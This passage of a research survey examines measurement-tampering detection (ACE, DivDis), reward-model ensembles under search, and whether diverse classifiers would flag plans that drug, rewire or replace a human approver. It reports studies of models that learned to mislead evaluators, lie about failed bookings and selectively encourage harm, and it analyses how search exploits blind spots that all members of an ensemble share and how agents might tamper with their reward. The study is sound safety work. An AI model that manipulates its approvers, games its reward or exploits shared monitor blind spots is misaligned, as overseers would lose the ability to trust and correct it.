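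DivDis may have trailed because its loss favours far more disagreement than the data contain. All the measurements are positive in half of the untrusted diamond programs, and the diamond is present in about 40%. Two independent heads that predicted positives at those rates would disagree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of the pool, whereas the true concepts disagree on about 10%. ACE's bound was close to the true rate of disagreement.

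Daniels and colleagues caution against comparing their scores directly with those that Roger and colleagues published. In Roger and colleagues' results, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. When Daniels and colleagues ran it, the share of wrongly ordered pairs in the stories fell from 14% to about 4%. They suspect the change came from small differences in how they trained the measurement predictor, such as the random start and the order of the data, but they do not rule out something more substantial. If chance in training can matter that much, a gap of less than 1% between ACE and the best method is weak evidence of which is better.

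The best method, probing for evidence of tampering, needs examples in which the measurements contradict one another because somebody tampered badly. ACE would be most useful where there are no such examples. Daniels and colleagues suggest that methods like ACE might help against an AI system sophisticated enough never to leave these contradictions, but they did not test this by removing the contradictory examples from the pool.

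### Three features of the task that helped

Fake positives made up 10% of the untrusted pool, so a batch of 64 had about six examples on which the two concepts differ, and nearly every batch contained some for ACE to find. Roger and colleagues justify including this much tampering by saying that they want to stop training from systematically rewarding it, and can tolerate some as long as the detector eventually learns to drive it down to zero. A company cannot let approvers be drugged in order to collect examples, but it could write descriptions of such plans and add them to the pool.

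Those descriptions might not need to cover every trick. Roger and colleagues tested their own methods on programs whose harder actions came only from templates not used in training, and the scores were similar. But the same people had written all the templates, and the training data included many other ways of fooling the same three sensors.

The second feature that helped was that disagreement could go only one way. Daniels and colleagues could assume that tampering never happened when the outcome was good, which leaves only one kind of conflict:

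| Is the diamond there? | Are all the measurements positive? | What ACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allows the heads to agree |
| No | No | Allows the heads to agree |
| No | Yes | Trains the heads to disagree on the likeliest examples |
| Yes | No | Never asks for this disagreement |

The direction of the disagreement also identified the intended head. Whenever the diamond and the measurements conflict, the diamond is missing, so the head that ACE trains to output "no" in those cases must be the one meant to follow the diamond. Knowing how tampering works replaced the labels needed to choose a head in the bird experiments.

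The company could copy part of this by having ACE look only for disagreements like the one over the coffee plan and treating the rejecting head as the one that follows endorsement. But this identifies the right head only if the heads have learned the right concepts. If ACE instead trains the heads to differ on whether a plan is written in Portuguese, the company would select a head that rejects plans for being in Portuguese.

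Roger and colleagues also removed a difficult case from the diamond test. Sometimes the diamond is still in the vault, but a sensor would have given a positive result without it, perhaps because the protector also added a hard rock. They kept such programs in the training data but not in the test set, because they consider either a detector of diamonds or a detector of tampering good enough to remove the incentive to tamper, and the two would judge these programs differently. For approvals, the matching case is the security training course, which alters the approver with her consent. A perfect score on the diamond test would not show how a classifier would treat that course.

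### A faked sensor and a changed judge

Researchers count some attacks on people as measurement tampering. Greenblatt (2023), in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, lists "threatening annotators" as an example, along with replacing a camera feed and disabling tests. Drugging the approver seems to belong on the same list. But a changed judge differs from a faked sensor in several ways, most of which make the approval problem harder.

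A sensor is only a means of finding out about the diamond. If the robber replaces the camera feed, somebody can still open the vault and see whether the diamond is there. But the company is trying to predict the approver's judgement itself. Once she has drunk the coffee, both the measurement and the thing the company would use to check it have been altered, so no independent check remains.

Roger and colleagues think that tampering may be easier to detect than other things an AI system knows and its overseers don't, partly because failed attempts leave evidence. For example, if an AI system hacks only one of two cameras, their footage won't match. They note that a single yes-or-no measurement is not enough for this, and the role-holder rule records only a single yes. The company could collect more measurements by giving the approver a medical check, comparing her reasons with those she gave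 last month, and also asking her deputy. A clumsy drugging would then produce contradictions that probing for evidence of tampering could use. But an approver and her deputy often disagree for innocent reasons, and Roger and colleagues' methods did much worse on the two of their four datasets where contradictory measurements are common without tampering.

The largest difference is in how the right answer is determined. In the diamond dataset, the true outcome is a fact about a Python list. In the stories, it is GPT-4's answer to a question the designers wrote, which is less certain but still gives every story a definite label. Roger and colleagues expect tampering detection to help with concrete, short-term outcomes that are clear to people, such as whether a power plant is producing electricity or just buying and reselling it. Whether the approver would endorse a plan if she were well informed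 and unaltered is not clear in this way, because people can disagree about what counts as altering her.

The discussion under Greenblatt's post centres on this disagreement. One participant argued that manipulating users blends gradually into pleasing them, so penalising outputs that look manipulative may only teach a system to manipulate less visibly, whereas tampering directly with the reward system is clearly separate from the desired behaviour. Another called the difference between valid and invalid ways of raising a supervisor's scores "a value judgement", though one that language models could probably make moderately well. A defender of the approach listed "brain hacking" of human raters among the main threats and hoped that it would look clearly different inside the model from honest ways of earning a high rating, but conceded that some cases fall in between.

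Drugged coffee is an easy case on any of these views. But Greenblatt acknowledges that researchers have no definition of measurement tampering precise enough to settle whether a given dataset has the right structure. To score a detector on altered approvers, the company would first have to decide whether the training course, a persuasive but one-sided memo and a week of exhausting meetings each count as tampering. The detector's AUROC would then partly reflect those decisions.

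Model size matters too, but it is unclear in which direction. CodeGen-350M and Pythia-1B are much smaller than current language models. Roger and colleagues found that detection on the diamonds dataset got worse with even smaller Pythia models, so larger ones might separate the concepts better. Larger models might also make the heads unnecessary for simple cases. Roger and colleagues say that just asking a capable language model would solve at least some of their datasets, and they obtained the true labels for the stories by asking GPT-4. A current model could presumably recognise that the coffee plan drugs somebody if the description says so.

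They chose small models because they were thinking of harder cases, in which a model can work out more from a plan than any person can. If asked whether the diamond is there, such a model might report what people would believe, since human writing contains many examples of human beliefs and few answers that go beyond human understanding. A plan that alters the approver through a long chain of innocent-looking steps would be such a case, and neither dataset contains anything like it. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the ACE result on tampering and no test of it on larger models.

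Templates and prompts produced the examples before any detector existed, so the scores apply to tampering that had not been adapted to avoid detection.

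## Ensembles of reward models when outputs are selected by search

The tampering benchmark tests detectors on fixed examples, but a planning system generates many candidate plans and proposes the one that scores best, so it tends to select plans that a classifier wrongly approves. Most evidence about this comes from language models trained on human feedback, where a reward model learns from human judgements to score outputs. Researchers combine several reward models for much the same reason that the company might combine several approval classifiers, although the reward models in an ensemble usually differ only by chance.

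### Best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning and over-optimisation

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest reward. This moves the output away from what the model would ordinarily write by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 1.8 for 16 responses and 8.2 for 10,000.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which in this setting maximises

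R(q, a) − β · ln[ π(a|q) / π_init(a|q) ].

Here R is the reward for answer a to prompt q, π is the model in training and π_init is the original model. The second term penalizes π for giving an answer much more often than the original model did, and β sets the penalty's weight.

Both kinds of search can lead to over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs falls. To measure this without the expense of human judges, Leo Gao and two colleagues (2023) used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of responses. They trained a smaller reward model on those labels, then searched for outputs that the smaller model scored highly while tracking the gold score. The gold score typically rose at first and then declined.

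### Ensembles that penalise disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this setup to test whether an ensemble would prevent the decline. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Mean optimisation uses the average score, worst-case optimisation uses the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus λ times the variance.

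Suppose five members score three plans, all of them poor except the first, and λ is 0.5:

| Plan | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest, useful plan | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| A plan that one member overrates | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| A plan that all five overrate | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

If the planner can choose only between the first two plans, the mean selects the bad one and both conservative rules select the honest one. If the third plan is also available, every rule selects it, since all five members overrate it.

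Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model. When they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human judges, the improvement was about 75%. The two conservative rules showed no over-optimisation in either case, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

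Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably worsening the final outputs, whereas a single reward model needed β = 0.2, which did make them worse. When training with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5 times under the mean rule and by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This suggests that the mean rule let the language model exploit individual members' mistakes.

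These are good results for ensembles, but another reward model, the gold model, judged the answers. If it and the five small models overrate the same kind of answer, the experiment counts that answer as a success.

### Errors that different pretraining does not remove

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences and labels from people. They suspected that ensembles like those of Coste and colleagues have too little variety because their members all start from the same pretrained language model. They therefore pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different seeds and trained five reward models from each copy, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. A "finetune ensemble" combines five reward models that share a pretrained copy, and a "pretrain ensemble" combines five from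 different copies.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. In the summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretrained copies each scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in image networks. Selection makes it matter more, because each reward model favours outputs that the others score lower.

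In the same task, summaries selected by a single large reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation under reinforcement learning when they used a separate language model as the judge.

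They then looked for errors the ensembles had not removed and found five. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, roughly half of the ensemble-trained assistant's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of those in the human preference data, where people did not favour lists. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that claims less is less likely to contradict its source. In each case, all members of the pretrain ensemble rewarded the change.

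Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. Search moves outputs into those regions, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### A blind spot of one plan in a thousand

Even a rare shared error is easy to find by search. Suppose that 0.1% of the plans a planner can generate exploit a blind spot common to every member of an ensemble. A search over 10,000 candidates then meets about

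10,000 × 0.001 = 10

plans that every member wrongly passes. The chance that it meets none is about 1 in 22,000. By contrast, someone who tests the ensemble on 100 randomly chosen candidates has a 90% chance of never encountering the blind spot.

Adding more members doesn't help once the shared errors dominate. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the approver would reject all 10,000 candidates, and that each member also wrongly passes 5% of the remaining plans through independent errors of its own. The expected number of plans that all J members wrongly pass is

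10,000 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05^J).

| Members | Bad plans that all members pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 510 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 |

How often the planner proposes one of those ten depends on how it chooses. Suppose half of the other candidates are acceptable and also pass. If the planner picks at random among the plans that pass, it picks one of the ten about once in 500 searches. If it picks the plan with the highest score, and the blind spot raises a plan's score above that of every honest plan, it picks one of the ten almost every time.

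Reinforcement learning can also make the exploiting plans more common. The policy that maximises the PPO objective multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(R/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If all the other plans score equally and the exploiting plans score 5β higher, the exploiting plans' share rises from 0.1% to about 13%. If they score 10β higher, it rises to about 96%.

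### Why low disagreement does not rule out a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a paper from August 2026, work out how much damage a search can do when judges' errors are correlated. They write each judge's score for a plan as the plan's true quality, plus a constant offset for that judge and prompt, plus an error that varies from plan to plan. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

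σ² · [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ].

If their offsets are equal, the expected disagreement between them, measured as the variance of their scores around the mean, is

σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

As the correlation rises, the error that averaging cannot remove grows and the visible disagreement shrinks.

Their main guarantee concerns the best of K candidates. The expected amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality is at most the average offset plus √(2v ln K). The expected loss of quality compared with the best candidate in the search is at most 2√(2v ln K). For errors with a normal distribution, v is the variance of the mean error. For five judges with σ = 1, no offsets and 10,000 candidates, the formulas give:

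| Correlation between errors | Variance of mean error | Expected disagreement | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 4.1 |

The bound for a single judge is 4.3, so five judges with a correlation of 0.9 are barely better than one, even though they seldom disagree.

The guarantee assumes that the tails of the errors are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a known spread. If the search adapts to earlier scores, this assumption must still hold given all the results so far. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that it can fail when a policy is trained against the judges, and that measuring the judges' covariance doesn't show that it holds.

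That last caveat matters when large errors are rare. Suppose the judges' only error is to overrate 0.1% of plans by 5 points. The variance of that error is just 0.025, and using it as v in the formula would suggest an overstatement of at most 0.7 for 10,000 candidates. But the search would nearly always find a plan overrated by 5. A valid v has to reflect the rare large error, which a small sample is likely to miss.

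Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a plan by 3 points, the scores are identical to those that accurate judges would give a plan that is 3 points better. Measuring the shared error therefore requires either structural assumptions about the errors or information from outside the ensemble, such as an exact checker. For approvals, the outside information would be the present approver's informed answer.

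The experiments are small. Simulations with normally distributed errors stayed within the bounds in all 120 configurations. In one test with real models, a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, five judges chose among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems, written by a model that answered just 3% correctly. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of selected answers that were correct by 2.8 percentage points on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores did reliably better than the plain mean. A version of the guarantee that doesn't assume normal errors was uninformative with 80 pairs of answers and would have needed around 100,000.

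Work on fixed questions also suggests that recent language models share many errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine frontier models from seven families were worth about two independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answer a question incorrectly choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

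But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. An alarm triggered by any disagreement could catch many errors that a majority vote misses, though it would also go off whenever a weak model made a mistake on an easy question. A planner searching for ways to avoid the alarm would look for cases like the remaining 1.6%, where all 15 models were wrong.

### Members trained to disagree

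Reward models trained with different random seeds may or may not disagree on inputs far from their training data. Training them to disagree, as in DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, could in principle make models differ where they would otherwise extrapolate in the same way. Under a worst-case rule, which gives each plan the lowest score from any member, one member that has learned to reject a kind of bad plan is enough to block plans of that kind.

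However, the training pushes members to disagree only on plans in the pool, and search may find plans unlike any of those. A developer could add the highest-scoring plans from each search to the pool and train again, which needs no labels. Each round could expose blind spots that the previous members shared. It could also produce members that reject whatever the search finds, and with a worst-case rule the system would then propose only plans much like those in the log.

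Reducing the shared blind spot may not be enough on its own either. If training for disagreement cut it from 0.1% of plans to 0.01%, a search over 10,000 candidates would still have a 63% chance of finding at least one plan that exploits it, and searching ten times as many candidates would cancel the improvement.

The tests of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE described above used fixed sets of inputs, so they did not measure how these methods perform under search. The closest work on reward models is a 2023 paper by Yuanzhao Zhai and colleagues on reinforcement learning with "diverse reward LoRA ensembles", where LoRA is a low-compute way to adapt a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues group it with the finetune ensembles, whose members share one pretrained model.

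The heads in DivDis and ACE share a body, so it matters whether ensemble members need to be separate networks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three reward heads on a shared body with three separate reward models by running PPO against each ensemble. The gold scores were similar, so sharing a body did little harm here, and both ensembles avoided much of the decline seen with a single reward model. The experiment did not test whether heads trained to disagree would do better.

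### Optimising against human evaluators

The same problem can arise with people, because a system trained on their approval may learn to produce whatever they approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then asked 35 people to judge the answers within three minutes and ten students to judge the programs within ten minutes.

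Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it raised the rate at which people approved their outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after training with a reward model designed for the task. The trained models invented supporting evidence and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones.

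Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that detects deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993, but it did no better than chance on their models. This is a reason to be cautious about the tampering results in the previous section, which also come from examples that researchers constructed.

A later reanalysis casts serious doubt on the original explanation for the misleading answers (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and found that the reward model for the story questions never saw the stories. The model being trained saw only short extracts, which made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model that reasons before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with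 no sign of over-optimisation.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The original experiment still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but those models had little chance of earning approval by being right. It is therefore better evidence about what happens when models can't succeed honestly than about ordinary training. A planner with an impossible target would also be unable to earn approval honestly.

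Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a setting where feedback rewards bad behaviour more directly. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. When a booking tool failed, users could not see the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

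In another environment, users asked whether they should try something harmful, and those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. It got better ratings by changing what happened to the raters, so this case is closer to the approver-altering plan than the false booking is. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and none of their experiments involved real users.

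Their most worrying result concerns a chatbot acting as a therapist. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, and the user descriptions hinted at which ones would. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change. An average over all users could miss this kind of failure, much as a random sample of plans could miss a rare blind spot. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them, but a planner that works with one approver for a year could learn a lot about her.

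Williams and colleagues then had a separate language model judge conversations and veto harmful ones before training. This resembles an ensemble in which the user and the judge must both approve. Vetoes reduced harm in several environments, but the booking model found a behaviour that both evaluators would pass. It stopped lying about its success and learned to talk users out of booking, which was subtler and which the judge often failed to recognise. Mixing safety examples into training helped little, even when they made up 75% of the data.

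Developers of commercial systems have encountered a milder form of the problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on a publicly used chat system whose developers trained models to predict whether a user will continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. These models' ratings of successive versions of the system were similar to those of the main reward model, but the developers judged them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. For example, users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a system trained on that signal would learn to flatter. The developers used the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate responses.

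## Would diverse classifiers flag a plan that drugs or rewires its approver?

No experiment so far has trained diverse classifiers on one person's verdicts and then tested them on a plan that would change that person. The best available answer comes from reasoning through the case in detail, using the closest experiments as a guide.

### Six plans and three readings of approval

Suppose the approver opposes deleting the archive because she thinks the company may need the old records. The planning system proposes six ways to get a yes, all of which would work. Each plan ends by deleting the archive once whoever holds the approver's role agrees. The neutral briefing would work because she has overestimated how often people use the archive, and a fair account of the facts would change her mind.

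The *reflection rule* is a third reading of "approved", alongside the endorsement rule and the role-holder rule. It counts a plan as approved if the approver would endorse it before anyone carried out any part of it, given as much time to think as she wanted and any facts and arguments she asked for.

| Plan | Endorsement rule | Role-holder rule | Reflection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral briefing: give her a balanced report on the archive | Approved | Approved | Approved |
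| One-sided briefing: give her a report that omits every reason to keep it | Rejected | Approved | Unclear |
| Flattery: praise her judgement for a month, then ask again | Approved | Approved | Rejected |
| Sedative: drug her coffee so that she agrees to anything | Rejected | Approved | Rejected |
| Rewiring: alter her brain so that she permanently cares only about cost | Rejected | Approved | Rejected |
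| Replacement: transfer her and appoint a successor who always says yes | Rejected | Approved | Rejected |

Some of these entries are assumptions about her character. She enjoys compliments and wouldn't object to them today, even knowing their purpose, but on reflection she would decide that they distort her decisions. She would object to a selective report now, but after more thought she might or might not accept that every department argues its own case.

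If one head followed the endorsement rule and another followed the role-holder rule, they would disagree on four of the six plans. Both would accept the flattery plan, so heads would disagree on it only if some head had learned the reflection rule. Heads that followed the endorsement and reflection rules would both reject the last three plans. This agreement would do no harm, since nobody would carry out the rejected plans.

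The last three plans look alike in the table, but small changes to a rule would separate them. A rule based on the approver's verdict a week later would catch the sedative, because the drug would have worn off and she would object. It would miss the rewiring, because she would go on endorsing the deletion however long she thought about it, so the reflection rule has to specify that she reflects before the operation.

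### What each method would require of 10,000 plans

Suppose the company assembles a pool of 10,000 plan descriptions, 200 of which are for plans that alter the approver. The endorsement and role-holder rules differ on exactly those 200, so the mix rate is 2%. The table shows how many splits each method's training aims for, and how long the approver would need to review them at five minutes each.

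| Method | Splits that training aims for | Splits that must concern something else | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 10,000 | 9,800 | 833 hours |
| DivDis, if each head approves half the plans | 5,000 | At least 4,800 | 417 hours |
| ACE with a 10% bound | At least 1,000 | At least 800 | 83 hours |
| ACE with a 1% bound | At least 100 | Possibly none | 8 hours |

DivDis would penalise the right pair of heads almost as heavily as two identical ones. If the role-holder rule approves 5,000 of the plans and the endorsement rule approves 4,800 of those and no others, the mutual information between them is about 0.61, compared with 0 for independent heads and 0.69 for identical balanced heads.

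ACE with a 1% bound trains the heads to disagree only on the 100 plans where they are most likely to disagree, and all of those could be plans that alter the approver. With a 10% bound, ACE also has to select 800 plans on which the two rules agree, which would pull the heads away from the correct rules.

These figures assume that the developer set ACE to look for disagreement in only one direction. If ACE divides a 1% bound evenly between the two directions, 50 of the 100 selected plans must be ones that the approver endorses now and the role-holder later rejects, but this pool contains no such plans.

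Batch size also matters. A batch of 64 plans from this pool contains on average only 1.3 that alter the approver, and about 27% of batches contain none, so ACE can only select plans about something else from those batches. With batches of 256, fewer than 1% contain none. A company that writes the 200 descriptions itself also knows roughly how many plans in its pool alter the approver, which gives it an advantage over the researchers who had to search for the right bound.

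### Why the yes can be easier to predict than the endorsement

In a standard AI alignment example, a system learns its goal from videos of happy humans. The videos fit both "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans". A very powerful system with the second goal might fill the universe with such videos. Even producing the first goal as a candidate would be progress, because a person could then choose it. The approval log is ambiguous in a similar way, except that a person takes the place of the camera.

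Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, another of Yudkowsky's research problems, explains why a learner may prefer the wrong candidate. One person places objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The designers want the system to learn the concept "strawberry", but each label results from a chain of causes. The strawberry reaches the pedestal, and the second person sees it, judges it to be a strawberry, and presses the button. A convincing plastic strawberry would also lead to a press, as would rewriting her brain or building a small robot to press the button.

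The later links in this chain predict the labels better than the earlier ones. If the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf, a rule about whatever makes the button go down can explain the label, but a rule about strawberries can't.

The rules fit the approval log equally well because it contains no slips, but a few slips would change that. Suppose the approver clicked "approve" by mistake on 5 of the 10,000 plans because the web form had loaded badly, and such mistakes continue at the same rate. A role-holder rule that accounts for the faulty form has zero error, while the endorsement rule has an error of 0.05%, so the endorsement rule is in the ε-optimal set only if ε is at least 0.0005. A developer who trains every head until it fits every label would train them all away from the endorsement rule, which is the one the company wants.

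Arbital also warns against settling the question by experiment. If the system makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether it counts, the person presses the button, and the result supports the wrong rule. The system would have to describe the hypothetical case in detail, perhaps from several points of view, and ask about it before acting. Classifiers that read plan descriptions suit this well, because the system can check whether the heads disagree about drugging the approver without carrying out the plan.

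### Agents that test where their reward comes from

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) applies a similar argument to an agent that acts on what it learns. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument using a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward.

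Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent can't tell which determines its reward. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which rules out the box, and from then on the agent has reason to control what the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent may decide that sending the reward itself pleased people, and that "no observation can refute that".

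The test can be worth running even if the agent strongly expects the number on the box to determine its reward. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and 1,000 rewards remain. If the reward instead depends on what the camera sees, showing it a paper with a 1 on it gains 0.4 each time, or about 400 in total. An agent that gives this possibility a 1% chance expects to gain about 4 from finding out, and it gives up less than one point of reward to run the test. For an agent that works for approval, drugging the approver is the equivalent of holding up the paper.

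The argument assumes that the agent plans over the long term in an environment it doesn't fully understand. It also assumes that the agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for its rewards, has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended, and can run the test without risking much reward. Cohen and Hutter's further conclusion, that such an agent would probably be incompatible with human survival, also assumes that the agent could defeat people in a direct contest over resources.

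Some critics reject the idea that an agent would care about reward at all. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably makes choices such as taking the reward without eating the pizza rather than eating the pizza without getting the reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza might instead just want pizza. The essay covers model-free policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, which adjust an agent's behaviour without using a learned model of its environment to plan. It therefore leaves open what happens with the planning agents that Cohen and colleagues describe.

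Another objection is that an agent may foresee the test's effect on it and decline to run the test. A monk, for example, may refuse a narcotic that he expects to feel better than any meditation, because it would change what he cares about. A defender can reply that the paper's argument covers any agent that treats reward as evidence about what counts as success, whatever its deeper reasons for wanting to succeed.

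Designers can also try to remove the incentive. One approach in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has the agent evaluate possible futures with its current reward function, so changing the function later gains it nothing. The endorsement rule works similarly, since it judges every plan by the approver's present views. But the designer still has to get those views into the function, and the approval log alone doesn't do that.

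The argument does not apply directly to a classifier trained once on a fixed log, because such a classifier runs no experiments. It does apply if the company retrains the classifier on new verdicts while the planner is working. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* notes that when an agent learns a reward function and maximises it at the same time, human feedback becomes a target for optimisation. A single successful drugging would add a coffee plan labelled "approved" to the log, and the next round of training would penalise any head that still followed the endorsement rule. The company therefore has to detect the split between the heads before the first such plan succeeds.

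Diverse classifiers would reliably catch a plan that alters its approver only if the pool includes such plans, the network represents what makes them different, some head responds to that difference in the right way, and a person picks out the resulting disagreement from all the others.

### Putting such plans in the pool

The company can write descriptions of such plans, much as GPT-4 wrote the bank-forgery stories. It can do this safely by leaving out doses and other details that would help somebody carry out the plans. The descriptions don't need labels, so the writer doesn't have to decide in advance whether flattery counts as altering the approver.

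Invented plans may differ from real ones in ways that have nothing to do with the approver. If a language model writes the 200 dangerous plans and the planning system writes the other 9,800, a head can separate them by style alone. The company could reduce this risk by having the same writer produce harmless plans with nearly the same wording. For example:

- "Order a sedative and add it to the approver's coffee before the budget meeting."
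- "Order a sedative and deliver it to the company's veterinary clinic before the budget meeting."

A head that responds only to the style or to the word "sedative" will treat these two plans alike.

A more basic objection is that if the company can write 200 such plans, it could ask the approver to label them and add them to the log. At five minutes each, this would take her about 17 hours, and her labels would count directly against the role-holder rule. For obvious cases this seems better, and no diverse-hypothesis method is necessary.

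Diverse classifiers are useful for kinds of plan that nobody thought to label. Suppose the approver has rejected plans to drug her and plans to rewire her, but the company never considered that a plan might replace her. "Reject anything that acts on her body" and "reject anything that bypasses her judgement" both fit the enlarged log, but only the second rejects transferring her and installing a compliant successor. Two heads could each learn one of these rules if the pool includes some transfers of that kind. A language model could generate thousands of varied descriptions for the pool without a person reading each one. The company would still depend on the model to produce kinds of interference that the company hadn't imagined, and a planner searching for high scores may find kinds that the model missed.

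### Whether the network represents the difference

The heads in DivDis and ACE share a network body. If that body produced identical features for "put a sedative in her coffee" and "put sugar in her coffee", no head could separate them. This is unlikely for a current language model, which has been trained on plenty of text about drugging people. In the tampering experiments, even a model with about a billion parameters represented enough for ACE to distinguish real profits from forged ones fairly well.

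It is less clear whether networks represent the difference between influencing someone with reasons and influencing her in other ways. Wen and colleagues' probe, for example, detected planted misbehaviour but not the misleading answers that emerged from training. A classifier could do well on plans involving sedatives by relying on a feature such as "this plan involves a crime", which would not help it detect flattery or a lawful transfer.

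A plan's description may also omit its effects on the approver. If the description is "Hold the approver's budget reviews at eleven at night for a month," the classifier has to infer that she will be too tired to object. If the planner writes its own descriptions, it can get more plans approved by leaving such effects out. The company could have a separate language model predict each plan's effects on the approver and add the prediction to the description. But all the heads would then depend on the same prediction, so if the model missed an effect, every head probably would too.

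The company could test this condition before training any diverse heads. It would collect matched pairs of plans that differ only in whether they alter the approver, train a simple labelled probe on the network's features for the drugging pairs, and test it on the replacement and flattery pairs. If the probe works on drugging but fails on the others, the network may represent drugging without representing what the six plans have in common. Success on the others would be encouraging, but it would only show that the information is present, and heads trained without those labels could still ignore it.

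### Whether any head follows the intended reading

*Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong* argues that an imagined AI system that learns human values from examples would fail because the intended concept is "a very small target to hit". Many other concepts fit the examples about as well, so two or three heads are unlikely to include one that exactly follows the approver's informed endorsement.

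An alarm only needs one head to reject the plan while another approves it, even if the rejection is for a crude reason. A head that rejects anything criminal would disagree with a role-holder head about both the sedative and the rewiring. I think pessimists too easily overlook how many different heads would reject the most violent plans, which differ from ordinary business in so many ways.

However, heads that reject plans for crude reasons would still make mistakes. The head that rejects crimes would pass the lawful transfer, the selective report and the flattery. A head that rejects changes of staff would catch the compliant successor but would also reject every ordinary promotion. Of the six plans, the sedative and the rewiring are most likely to make the heads disagree, the replacement is less likely to, and flattery is the least likely. Only the reflection rule separates flattery from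 the neutral briefing, so the company would need at least three heads. Daniels and colleagues ran ACE with two, and Benoit and colleagues found that extra heads did not help DivDis on photographs of birds.

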